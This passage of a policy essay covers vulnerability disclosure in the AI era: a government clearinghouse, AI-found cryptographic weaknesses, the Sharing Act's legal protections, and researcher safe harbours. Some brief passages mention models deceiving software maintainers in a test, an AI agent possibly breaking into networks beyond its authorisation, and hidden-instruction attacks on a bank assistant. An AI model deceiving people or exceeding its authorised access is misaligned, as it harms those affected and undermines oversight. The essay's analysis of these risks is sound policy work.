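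The hardest cases are flaws that companies share in confidence. A bank that joins Gold Eagle might insist on a non-disclosure agreement to protect itself. If officials then applied the exception that worried Crocker to the flaw, the agreement could remove the charter's presumption in favour of disclosure. The bank would do better to ask the government to promise to report the flaw to the product's maker by a certain date.

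A full exemption would stop agencies from formally deciding to withhold a flaw, but it wouldn't necessarily stop an intelligence agency from using the flaw in the weeks before the patch. Shutting the NSA out of Gold Eagle would be a significant loss, because the agency knows a great deal about foreign hackers and defends military networks. A rule could instead let the NSA's defenders see companies' reports but bar its hackers from using them.

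Other governments face the same conflict, and some, including China's, require companies to report flaws to the state. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) shares the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cyber adviser, who sees growing tension between offence and defence as the United States and China both develop AI that finds flaws. She wants disclosure to become a coordinated national and international effort. That will be difficult if each government suspects the others of withholding the most useful flaws.

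### The danger of one store

A clearinghouse has to store details of unpatched flaws while it checks them, and a thief who broke in could take them all. Cybersecurity Dive expects criminal gangs and hostile governments to try hard to break into the VINCE database. Theft from a government has caused serious damage before. The NSA kept EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, for years before a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained it and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many operators hadn't installed it. In May, criminals used the exploit to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England.

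Storing unpatched flaws in one place can make thefts rarer but much larger. Suppose 1,000 maintainers each hold five unpatched flaws and each has a 1% chance of a break-in every year. Thieves would steal an average of 50 flaws a year, five at a time. If one clearinghouse held all 5,000 flaws and had the same 1% chance of a break-in, the average would still be 50, but thieves would get all 5,000 at once about one year in a hundred, far more than anyone could patch quickly.

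A real clearinghouse would be worse than that. The maintainers still need their own copies, so the central store adds a new risk without removing the existing one. Attackers will also put much more effort into stealing 5,000 flaws than five. Gold Eagle may have better security than a volunteer's laptop, but it will also face more capable attackers.

The government's recent record isn't reassuring. Luta Security cites CISA's own account of how keys to its Amazon cloud services sat in a public GitHub repository for six months. Moussouris, the firm's founder, advises that a clearinghouse check every user and device instead of trusting anyone already inside the network, strictly limit who can see what, and plan for a break-in from the start.

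The clearinghouse can also store less data. If 100 reports arrive each day and each is kept for 180 days, it holds about 18,000 at a time. Keeping each report for only 30 days would reduce that to about 3,000. Gold Eagle could delete the working exploit once a maintainer has confirmed the flaw, and keep only enough information to recognise duplicates. It could also encrypt each report so that only the analyst and the maintainer handling the case can read it.

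Limiting analysts to a few cases makes them less likely to notice that two flaws share a cause, and deleted exploits can't be used to test a patch. It would be reasonable to accept these drawbacks for the most dangerous flaws and let analysts search the rest more freely.

Whatever its design, the clearinghouse should decide in advance what to do if its vulnerability data is stolen. It would need to tell every affected maintainer within hours, including those who don't have a patch, and would probably have to publish temporary defences for the worst flaws immediately. The government doesn't seem to have published such a plan for Gold Eagle.

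AI developers need the same precautions. Anthropic alone holds details of thousands of confirmed or reported flaws that are not known to have been patched, so a thief could already steal this kind of information without a government database.

### A weakness with no quick patch

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to do about weaknesses that no maintainer could repair. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found these weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps a bank password secret on its way to the bank and proves that a software update comes from its maker.

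Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced the weaknesses on 5 December. They wrote that the weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, have always existed and pose no immediate threat to the public. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates.

They also did not name the affected algorithms. But the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The companies urged everyone to adopt those standards sooner, which suggests the weaknesses are in the older methods they replace.

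The maintainers of a program like curl can correct a faulty line and release a new version. A weak encryption algorithm is harder to fix because it may be built into browsers, bank cards, phones and factory equipment from thousands of makers, and two devices can communicate only if both support the replacement. Some old equipment can't be updated. Replacing the algorithm also can't protect messages that a spy has already recorded and can decrypt later.

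The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Most others will take longer. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and that Google is aiming for 2029.

The model gives a rough estimate of how likely a secret is to survive such a long wait. If only ten parties know the method and discovery is slow, the earlier invented rates give attackers about a 96% chance of learning of it within three years. At RAND's much lower rate of rediscovery, the chance is still about 72%, mostly because of leaks. These figures shouldn't be taken as a forecast for cryptography, where an attacker may also need enormous computing power to use what they learn. But they suggest that secrecy can give people time to begin replacing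 the old methods, though it is unlikely to last until everyone has finished.

#### A warning without the method

The government and the companies told the public that a weakness existed and what to do about it, but not how it worked. On 2 December the NSA advised operators of national security systems to list the algorithms they use, identify equipment they can't update, and move to newer security settings for internet connections. In a joint statement with CISA and the National Cyber Director, it said recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also urged organisations with sensitive data to prepare faster, but recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

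Announcing the weakness without revealing the attack was sensible, because a bank can replace an algorithm without knowing how to break it. But rivals now know that there is something to find and may search harder. Outside cryptographers can't check whether the threat is distant, and people who have to pay for an expensive upgrade may doubt a warning with so little evidence behind it.

Secrecy also caused confusion. Otto connected the NSA's advice with papers that Anthropic had published two days earlier on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI later said the weaknesses they had reported were unrelated to those papers. A reader who knew only about the papers could have concluded that the *new* standards were the dangerous ones and put off adopting them, the opposite of what the government wanted.

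Anthropic had been much more open when nobody was at risk. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a deliberately shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Publishing them let other experts check the work and helped designers avoid the same mistakes.

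#### Did the NSA ask for a pause?

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that discussions began in the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results.

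The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for one. The accounts may not conflict completely, since an agency can ask for a halt to one line of research without considering that slowing AI. But the public can't tell exactly what officials requested.

A pause would protect against theft in a way that careful disclosure can't, because a company that hasn't worked out how to break an algorithm has no method for a spy to steal. If American developers were well ahead of everyone else, pausing for some months while the most important systems switched algorithms could reduce the risk.

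Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, disagreed with that approach. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supported closer cooperation with security agencies and caution about publishing discoveries that threaten systems in use. But she thought slowing the research itself would be a mistake, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for decades to break it and failed. Goldwasser has a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

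In the model, a pause lowers the chance of a leak but not the chance of independent discovery. Goldwasser is therefore right to oppose a long pause, since foreign researchers with similar models would have years to catch up. Her argument is less decisive against a short pause because it depends on how far behind those researchers are, which neither she nor the companies can know with confidence. A pause would also stop defenders from learning whether the replacement methods have weaknesses of their own, which is what everyone most needs to know before spending years installing them.

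The NSA's position is awkward because it both breaks and protects codes. An agency that alone knew how to defeat a common form of encryption would have a great advantage. Nobody seems to have said publicly whether the government put these weaknesses through its equities process. But the NSA also urged operators to abandon the older methods quickly, which would make little sense if its main aim were to keep exploiting them.

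Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a company that sells tools for managing encryption, told Otto that the change would be hardest for infrastructure operators short of money or staff. A small water company may still be using the old algorithms long after Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced theirs, and it cannot find out whether the method is still secret.

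## What legal protection do companies and researchers have when they share?

A company's lawyers may want to keep a flaw secret even when its engineers want to report it. Customers could sue if the report contains their details. A regulator could treat the report as an admission of wrongdoing, and a journalist could request a copy under public-records law. Companies that discuss flaws with competitors worry about antitrust law. Others fear breaking a confidentiality contract or losing legal privilege, the right to keep communications with their lawyers out of court.

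The 2015 Sharing Act (6 U.S.C. §§ 1501–1510) at least partly addresses most of these fears. It protects a company that shares in the way the Act permits, but it doesn't excuse what the company did, or failed to do, before it shared. The protection is temporary, and in early December 2026 it was days from expiring.

### What does the Act let companies share?

The Act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The definition of an indicator in section 650 of the U.S. Code includes traces of an attack, such as a hostile internet address, and any information "necessary to describe or identify" an attacker's reconnaissance, a way to defeat a security control, the harm an incident caused or a security vulnerability. Information about an unpatched flaw can therefore qualify, as can much of an incident report.

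A defensive measure is anything that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a rule that blocks a malicious file. The definition excludes anything that damages or breaks into somebody else's computer, so the Act doesn't protect a company that hacks its attacker.

Under DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), for example, a software maker may share a flaw it has found in its own product, and a researcher may share a way to break into industrial equipment. Background details qualify only if they are necessary to describe the threat or the flaw. The guidance doesn't have the force of law, so a court could interpret the Act differently.

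To be protected by the Act, a company must also share for a cybersecurity purpose and first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Section 1503 of the U.S. Code lets it do this by hand or with software. If a bank shares a fraudulent email, for example, it can normally leave in the sender's address but should take out the names of the customers who received it. A company that skips these steps loses the protection, but it hasn't necessarily broken the law.

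These definitions fit some AI problems better than others. A hidden instruction that makes a bank's AI assistant reveal customers' records fits well, because it is a way to defeat a security control. Distillation, or copying a model through its answers, fits less clearly, because a rival may have used the model as any customer would, and the Act excludes conduct that breaks only a consumer product's terms of service. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, sees a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires but would still add distillation attacks, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

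The Act probably doesn't cover a developer's warning that its model can help someone make a biological weapon. The Act covers sharing for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting computer systems or the information on them, while this warning is meant to protect people from disease. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange such warnings under their own agreement, and the Act may not protect them when they do.

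### Lawsuits and the approved channel

Section 1503 lets a company share an indicator "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it can share even where a privacy law would otherwise forbid it. Section 1505 of the U.S. Code requires courts to promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a private entity for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the Act.

A bank has this protection whatever channel it uses to warn another bank or an ISAC. To be protected when it sends an indicator electronically to the federal government, it generally has to use a process that DHS runs. DHS and DOJ list several ways into that process, including an automated feed, a web form and email. The Act makes two exceptions: a company may follow up with any federal agency about an indicator it has already shared, and a regulated company may tell its own federal regulator about a threat. A bank may email the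 FBI directly about a new flaw, but it can't count on a court to dismiss a resulting lawsuit.

Congress designed the approved channel to spread warnings quickly, which is a drawback for anyone sharing an unpatched flaw. Indicators that arrive in real time go automatically to the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Controls can delay delivery only if the heads of all seven agree to them. Fast, wide distribution suits a hostile internet address but not an unpatched flaw, so a company may have to let more people see the flaw in exchange for better protection from lawsuits. The seven agencies could reduce the problem by agreeing to handle unpatched flaws separately.

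Companies that worry about intelligence agencies get only partial reassurance. The President can approve a second agency to receive information after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but can't choose the Department of Defense, including the NSA. The Department of Defense still receives what companies share through the DHS channel. Federal agencies may use the information only for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity, preventing a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, protecting children, and prosecuting fraud, espionage or the theft of trade secrets.

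Breaking into a foreign government's computers is not on that list. But under section 1507 of the U.S. Code, nothing in the Act affects "authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities". An agency could use that provision to argue for more freedom than the list appears to allow.

### Regulators, competitors and contracts

Federal, state and local regulators may not use a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action, but they may use it to help write or carry out cybersecurity rules. Because the restriction covers only lawful activities, a regulator could argue that it wouldn't apply if a bank took 90 days to repair a flaw that a rule required it to repair within 30. The Act also leaves every existing reporting duty in place, and a regulator can still find the same flaw through its own inspection.

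Public-records requests are less of a concern. The federal government must withhold shared indicators requested under the Freedom of Information Act, and state records laws don't apply to them. A court may still require disclosure in a criminal case.

The antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange indicators and help one another deal with threats, but it doesn't let them fix prices, divide up markets, organise boycotts or exchange plans for future competition. Two AI developers could therefore compare a jailbreak that works on both their models. The exemption would be less likely to protect them if one added that its next model would come out in March, or if both agreed to delay their releases until they had repaired the weakness. This limit is a problem because a joint delay might sometimes be the safest response.

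Sharing an indicator with the federal government does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection, and a company can mark what it sends as its own proprietary information. The Act does not extend this protection of privilege to sharing between companies. A bank whose lawyers commissioned an investigation might therefore waive privilege by sending their findings to an ISAC, whereas sending them to DHS would be safer.

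The law is least settled on contracts. Section 1505 requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over sharing, but section 1507 preserves existing contracts. Suppose a bank has promised to keep a software supplier's code confidential, then shares a flaw that reveals some of it. The supplier could argue that its contract survives, while the bank could argue that the court must dismiss the claim. The bank would do better to include a clause in the original contract that lets it report security flaws.

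### A bank reports a flaw to Gold Eagle

Suppose an AI model finds that customers logged in to a bank's website can read other people's statements by changing a number in the web address. The bank wrote the software itself. An employee had warned about the flaw in March, but nobody fixed it. In October, the bank sends the model's findings to Gold Eagle.

The flaw is almost certainly an indicator, because the Act lists vulnerabilities and the guidance allows software makers to share flaws in their own products. It makes no difference whether a person or a model found the flaw. The bank has to remove any real statements from its demonstration. It should also leave out the story of the March warning, because nobody needs it to understand the flaw and the Act may not protect it.

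Who receives the report is much less clear. The Act defines a federal entity as a department or agency, or a component of one, and its definition of a private entity includes non-profit organisations. Carnegie Mellon, the university whose staff helped build Gold Eagle and run the older VINCE platform, looks like a private entity under that definition. If so, a report to the university counts as private sharing, and the bank doesn't need to use the DHS channel to be protected from lawsuits. But the bank also doesn't get the promises about privilege and regulators that apply to information provided to the government.

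K&L Gates advises companies not to assume that a university-run platform counts as the government or that it satisfies the channel requirement. Someone could still argue that the bank is sharing with the government because the university collects reports on the government's behalf. If the university forwards the report to CISA, the university has to meet the Act's conditions again, because the DHS and DOJ guidance treats each transmission as a separate act of sharing. The limits on regulators probably apply from then on, since they protect information provided to the government regardless of who sent it.

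If Gold Eagle is itself a federal system, legal protection may depend on whether it belongs to the DHS process. CISA, which is part of DHS, helps run Gold Eagle, but Treasury leads it. A national bank might also rely on the exception for regulators, because its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is part of the Treasury, but that would offer little reassurance to a bank that is afraid of its regulator.

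A White House official has said that Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections, which suggests that the administration believes they apply. The administration could remove most of the doubt by stating in writing that reports to Gold Eagle enter the DHS process, or the President could approve Treasury as a second receiving agency. Either step would cost little compared with building the clearinghouse.

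Even then, the Act wouldn't protect the bank from a customer who sues because a thief read her statements in June. She is suing the bank for leaving the flaw unrepaired for months, rather than for telling Gold Eagle about it. She can't get the report through a public-records request, but her lawyers can demand the bank's internal emails, including the one from March. If the thief took enough information, other laws may also require the bank to notify customers and regulators.

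*The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning, two days after the launch, that giving vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The warning is reasonable while the platform's status is uncertain. But much of the exposure comes from the flaw and the bank's delay, so staying silent wouldn't remove it. A bank that stays silent and then suffers a second theft will probably find it harder to defend itself.

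Companies may also worry about receiving reports. The Act creates no duty to act on a warning, but it doesn't stop a customer from arguing under ordinary negligence law that a company knew about a danger and ignored it. A company that joins a sharing programme therefore needs staff to read the reports it receives.

### Protected infrastructure information and contract terms

A bank could also use the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) programme, which CISA runs under a law Congress passed in 2002. A company voluntarily submits information about the security of critical infrastructure with a written request for protection, and CISA checks whether the submission qualifies. The information can't be customarily in the public domain. It can include security tests, known weaknesses and repair plans, so the bank could submit the history of its flaw along with the technical details.

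The PCII programme helps fill a gap in the 2015 Sharing Act. If the bank made its submission in good faith, nobody may use that document directly in a civil lawsuit without the bank's written consent. The customer could still sue and obtain the March email from the bank. This is a sensible compromise because it lets the bank be frank with the government without taking away the customer's claim.

| | 2015 Sharing Act | PCII programme | Contract |
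|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit over the act of sharing | Courts must dismiss it if the company met the conditions | No general immunity | Limits claims only by those who sign |
| Report as evidence about the flaw | No specific ban | No direct use in civil cases without consent | Limits only those who sign |
| Public-records request | Exempt | Exempt | Can't override records law |
| Use by regulators | Limited | Limited | Limits only those who sign |
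| End date | 11 December 2026 | None | As agreed |

Only trained officials who need PCII may read it, which makes it slower than an automated feed, but this restriction is an advantage when a flaw is unpatched. However, the bank has to submit the flaw to the PCII programme, and the government doesn't appear to have said whether a report to Gold Eagle can receive the same protection. AI developers may find it harder to qualify, because AI is not one of the government's critical infrastructure sectors. They would have a better argument if the flaw affected a bank or power company that used their model.

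In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Wiley Rein suggests contract terms as a fallback when the Act has lapsed or may not apply. The bank could ask Gold Eagle to agree on who may read its report, how long to keep it and whether to remove the bank's name. Such terms can be more precise than a statute and are especially useful with private projects. But the customer in the example never signed the contract, so it can't affect her lawsuit. A small company may also have to accept whatever terms it is offered.

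### Why does the Act keep expiring?

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life. Since that ended, short extensions, mostly attached to government spending bills, have kept it going with interruptions.

| Date | What happened | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expired | None |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress restored it | 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | The Act expired again | None |
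| 3 February 2026 | Congress restored it | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Congress extended it before it could expire | 11 December 2026 |

*Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the most recent extension. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) counts the same two gaps as the table. Other accounts mention more gaps. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026), for example, says the Act has lapsed "a handful of times".

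On 8 December, House leaders introduced another stopgap. Matishak reports that it would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the Act. Neither chamber had passed it when he wrote, three days before the deadline.

If the Act expires, section 1510 keeps its protections in force for actions taken before the end date. But a disclosure case can last for months, and each transmission is a separate act of sharing. If the bank reported its flaw on 10 December and Congress let the Act expire the next day, the report would remain protected, but a new technical analysis sent in January might not be. Congress can close such a gap afterwards by making a renewal retroactive, but the bank's lawyers have to advise it before they know whether Congress will do so.

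#### The renewal proposals

Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend the Act until the end of September 2035. One makes no other changes, while the other, which he introduced during the autumn 2025 shutdown, would also have covered the gap retroactively and renamed the law. In the House, Andrew Garbarino's bill would also extend the Act through 2035, with some changes. The House Homeland Security Committee approved it unanimously in 2025, but it hadn't reached the floor by October 2026, according to Roll Call.

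Business groups also want a ten-year extension. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported on 2 November that banks, utilities and other industries had asked Congress to put the extension into the annual defence bill. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, described their argument that AI has made renewal urgent. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. Experts whom the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, consulted for a report on AI and cybersecurity also favoured long-term renewal.

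Michael Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal of the current text, which would give Congress time to add information that AI companies need to share. Congress could still make such changes after a ten-year renewal, but it would lose a deadline that might prompt it to act. Daniel's plan is reasonable if lawmakers use the time well, though their record since 2025 suggests that a second deadline could also bring another lapse.

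#### Rand Paul's objection

The main obstacle to a long-term renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He told Roll Call he would support one if it included his free speech amendment, which would forbid the government from sending the FBI to threaten social media companies over what their users post. Paul is angry about CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence the moderation of posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Peters has accused him of confusing the agency with the 2015 Sharing Act, which people often call "CISA 2015".

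Government pressure on social media companies can threaten free speech, whether or not Paul is right about those particular cases. But the Act is an odd place to address it. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes anything the First Amendment protects, and election posts aren't flaws in computer systems. Letting the Act expire wouldn't stop officials from calling social media companies. Congress could consider Paul's amendment as a separate bill, though he would then lose the bargaining power that the Act's deadlines give him.

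The deadlock may end soon. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, a co-sponsor of Peters's simpler bill, to lead the committee. A ten-year renewal would then need other supporters to advance it, because Peters is retiring.

### Can companies and officials meet in private?

Some information is easier to discuss in person than to submit in writing. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires groups that advise the government to announce their meetings, admit the public and make their records available for inspection. This openness is good for most advice, but it would be reckless when a group is discussing how someone could shut down a power station.

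In 2006 DHS created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) and exempted it from those requirements, so industry representatives and officials could discuss threats and plans in private. DHS ended CIPAC in March 2025, which left many of these groups without their usual legal basis for meeting. CISA established the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, sixteen months later.

An exemption from open-meeting rules lets companies and officials meet in private, but it doesn't stop a customer from suing or make everything said there a cyber threat indicator. A bank that reveals a new flaw to officials at a meeting may also have bypassed the DHS channel. It is safer to submit the flaw to DHS first and discuss it afterwards, because the Act expressly allows agencies and companies to talk about an indicator that somebody has already shared.

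### Researchers who find flaws

The 2015 Sharing Act also covers individuals. It defines a private entity to include "any person", so an independent researcher who shares information about a flaw has the same protection from lawsuits as a bank. But the more serious legal risk usually comes from how the researcher found the flaw. The Act lets people monitor someone else's computers only with the owner's written consent.

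The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation in many circumstances. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline such charges when the person was doing good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must try to avoid harming anyone. The results must be used mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it doesn't qualify.

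K&L Gates warns that this is only a policy for prosecutors. A later administration can change it, and a researcher can't enforce it in court. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own computer-crime law. A researcher who reports a flaw in a hospital's website may have little to fear from federal prosecutors but still receive a threatening letter from the hospital's lawyers. The surest protection is permission in advance, which many companies give in the published rules of their disclosure programmes.

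AI makes some research legally easier. A person who runs a model on a downloaded copy of curl doesn't enter anybody else's computer, so the 1986 law is rarely a concern. But an AI agent told to test one company's website could break into a supplier's network without anyone's authorisation. A prosecutor would presumably ask what limits the researcher had set and how closely they had watched the agent. In the UK AI Security Institute's test in July, models deceived real software maintainers, which shows that even professional testers can make mistakes in limiting and supervising AI.

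### Safe harbours for testing AI

Testing a hosted AI model is legally harder than testing curl, because every experiment runs on the developer's computers and under the developer's terms. Those terms may forbid what the researcher needs to do, such as trying to defeat a safeguard. The Justice Department's policy is about security flaws, so it covers an attempt to make an assistant reveal private messages, but it less clearly covers a test of whether a hiring model rejects women more often than men.

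Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers adopt a legal and a technical safe harbour for researchers who test their models in good faith and follow their disclosure rules. A developer would promise not to sue these researchers under the first, and not to suspend their accounts under the second. The technical safe harbour may matter more from day to day, because a developer can quickly close an account without going to court, ending months of work.

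A copyright decision from October 2024 supports their emphasis on accounts. On the Copyright Office's advice, the Librarian of Congress refused researchers an exemption from the ban on bypassing digital locks, which they had wanted so that they could study generative AI for bias and other harms. The office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the developers' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

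Developers can reasonably object to a blanket promise of protection, because a researcher testing a jailbreak and a criminal using one may type the same words, and the criminal would readily claim to be doing research. Longpre and his colleagues suggest that developers could let trusted outsiders, such as universities, decide who gets protected access, or could let suspended researchers appeal. Requiring approval in advance is safer for the most dangerous tests, such as those involving biological weapons. But it favours people with well-known employers, and many people who are good at finding software flaws have worked alone.

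For ordinary tests, an appeal with a short deadline would be fairer. The developer could suspend a suspicious account at once, then restore it within a few days if the researcher showed what they had tested and had already reported their findings. This would occasionally give someone who lied a second chance, but the developer could limit that risk by monitoring restored accounts more closely, and it would have the researcher's report in the meantime.

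## Does voluntary sharing work, and would a duty to report work better?

Nobody appears to have shown that voluntarily sharing threat information prevents attacks. The number of participants in the US government's main sharing programme fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, and by the end one company was supplying most of the information. A duty to report could reach companies that now stay silent. But most existing duties don't cover flaws that nobody has exploited, which are most of what AI finds. They also don't require an AI developer to warn an organisation that the developer's model has broken into.

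### Why share with a competitor?

Suppose two banks each detect a different new attack. Writing a warning costs a bank 3 units, including staff time, legal advice and the risk that customers hear about the attack. The warning is worth 5 units to the other bank and nothing to the sender, which has already seen the attack. The table gives Bank A's gain first, then Bank B's.

| | Bank B shares | Bank B stays silent |
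|---|---|---|
| Bank A shares | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| Bank A stays silent | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

Both banks do better if both share than if neither does. But each bank saves 3 by staying silent, whatever the other does. If they deal with each other only once and consider only their own gain, neither will share. The waste grows with the number of members. In a centre of 100 banks, one bank's silence would save it 3 and cost the others a total of 495.

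Legal protection alone doesn't solve this problem. Even if it cuts the cost of a warning from 3 to 1, each bank still saves 1 by staying silent. Protection helps more when the banks deal with each other repeatedly and each stops sharing with a partner that holds back. A silent bank then gains 5 once but loses the benefit of every later exchange. In this example, a bank does at least as well by sharing if the chance of another exchange is always at least 60%. At the lower cost, the chance need only be 20%.

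That threat works only if each bank can tell when the other is withholding information. Staff in an ISAC who know one another may notice that a member never contributes, which they couldn't do in a large anonymous feed.

The incentive problem is milder for flaws in shared software. A bank that reports a flaw in curl gets a safer version in return. The problem is worst for incident reports, because the victim has already suffered the attack and may only harm itself by describing it.

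Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, analysed a more general model in which firms also choose how much to spend on security. Sharing lets each firm reach the same level of security for less money, so firms spend less. Security can still improve overall if the shared information makes up for the lower spending. But without an added incentive, each firm tries to use the others' information without contributing its own, and they all invest too little.

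Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, modelled information sharing between firms that compete for customers. They found that spending on security and sharing information reinforce each other. Sharing was also more valuable to larger firms and in more competitive industries, even though close rivals might seem to have the most to hide.

The models differ on whether sharing reduces security spending because they assume different benefits from security. In Gordon and his colleagues' model, a rival's knowledge can replace some of a firm's own work. In Gal-Or and Ghose's, better security also affects how firms compete for customers. Neither model measures what real companies do. But the leading AI developers are large and sell similar products, so Gal-Or and Ghose's model gives some reason to expect them to benefit from exchanges like the Frontier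 Model Forum's.

### The government's automated feed

CISA has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free and voluntary programme, since 2016. Participants' computers send it threat indicators and defensive measures, which it passes to the other participants without naming the source. AIS is a useful test of voluntary sharing because the DHS inspector general has repeatedly audited it. The figures below come from the latest audit, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

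| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The totals depended mostly on whether one big contributor was taking part. In 2022 a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped sharing. In March 2024 a private cybersecurity platform joined, and that year it supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

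The loss of participants is a clearer sign of trouble. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of federal participants fell from 52 to 18, and the number of non-federal participants fell from 252 to 87. In a 2024 audit, the inspector general partly blamed CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data, The Record reported. CISA then began developing a strategy but hadn't finished it by the next audit.

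The programme had problems even when it was growing. DHS OIG (2020) recommended that CISA get participants to share more, upgrade its systems and hire staff for training and outreach. DHS OIG (2022) found that participation had risen in 2019 and 2020, but that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. Participants have told CISA that the difficulty of finding what matters to their own industry troubles them more than the amount of data.

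It is hard to say whether AIS made anyone safer. For the latest audit, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, all of them private organisations. Those the auditors interviewed called AIS useful and effective, but participants who ignored the feed probably had less reason to reply, so their praise is weak evidence. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. That could be good value if it prevents a few serious break-ins, but the auditors didn't estimate how many it has prevented.

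In 2023 CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures with a small number of infrastructure companies. In 2024 it shared none, having decided that the successes didn't justify the technology and staff required.

Some organisations that left AIS may have turned to an ISAC or a commercial service, so the programme's decline doesn't show that voluntary sharing as a whole is failing. But legal protection was not enough to keep participants in the programme, since the 2015 Sharing Act was in force throughout those years.

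### What can the other studies show?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) was more positive, concluding in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that the 2015 Sharing Act had helped the government and others share information. All seven responsible agencies had written the required procedures, and inspectors general had found that agencies shared information promptly and removed personal details first. This is good evidence that the agencies did what Congress asked, but it doesn't show how much companies would have shared without the Act or how many attacks the information stopped.

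GAO brought together experts from government, industry and universities for *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). Several named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts also saw uncertainty about liability as a major reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools. Experts can identify obstacles that an audit of one programme would miss, but their opinions don't measure how much sharing each obstacle prevents.

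Independent studies of ISAC members are rare, partly because the centres keep their exchanges confidential. In a study published in 2019, Alain Mermoud and colleagues surveyed 262 members of Switzerland's national sharing centre and found that members' attitudes and expectations were associated with how much they said they shared. That fits the example of the two banks, in which each bank's choice depends on what it expects from the other. But the survey relied on members' own accounts and didn't test whether sharing reduced attacks.

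A new centre could produce better evidence. If more small hospitals applied to an AI-ISAC than it could take at once, it could admit them in random order and compare break-ins at members with those at hospitals still waiting. The comparison would need many hospitals and probably several years, because serious break-ins at any one hospital are uncommon.

### Did sharing fall when the law lapsed?

The 2015 Sharing Act lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and for a few days the following winter. If legal protection matters as much as industry groups say, sharing should have fallen during the lapses. Nobody appears to have published figures on sharing from before, during and after either one.

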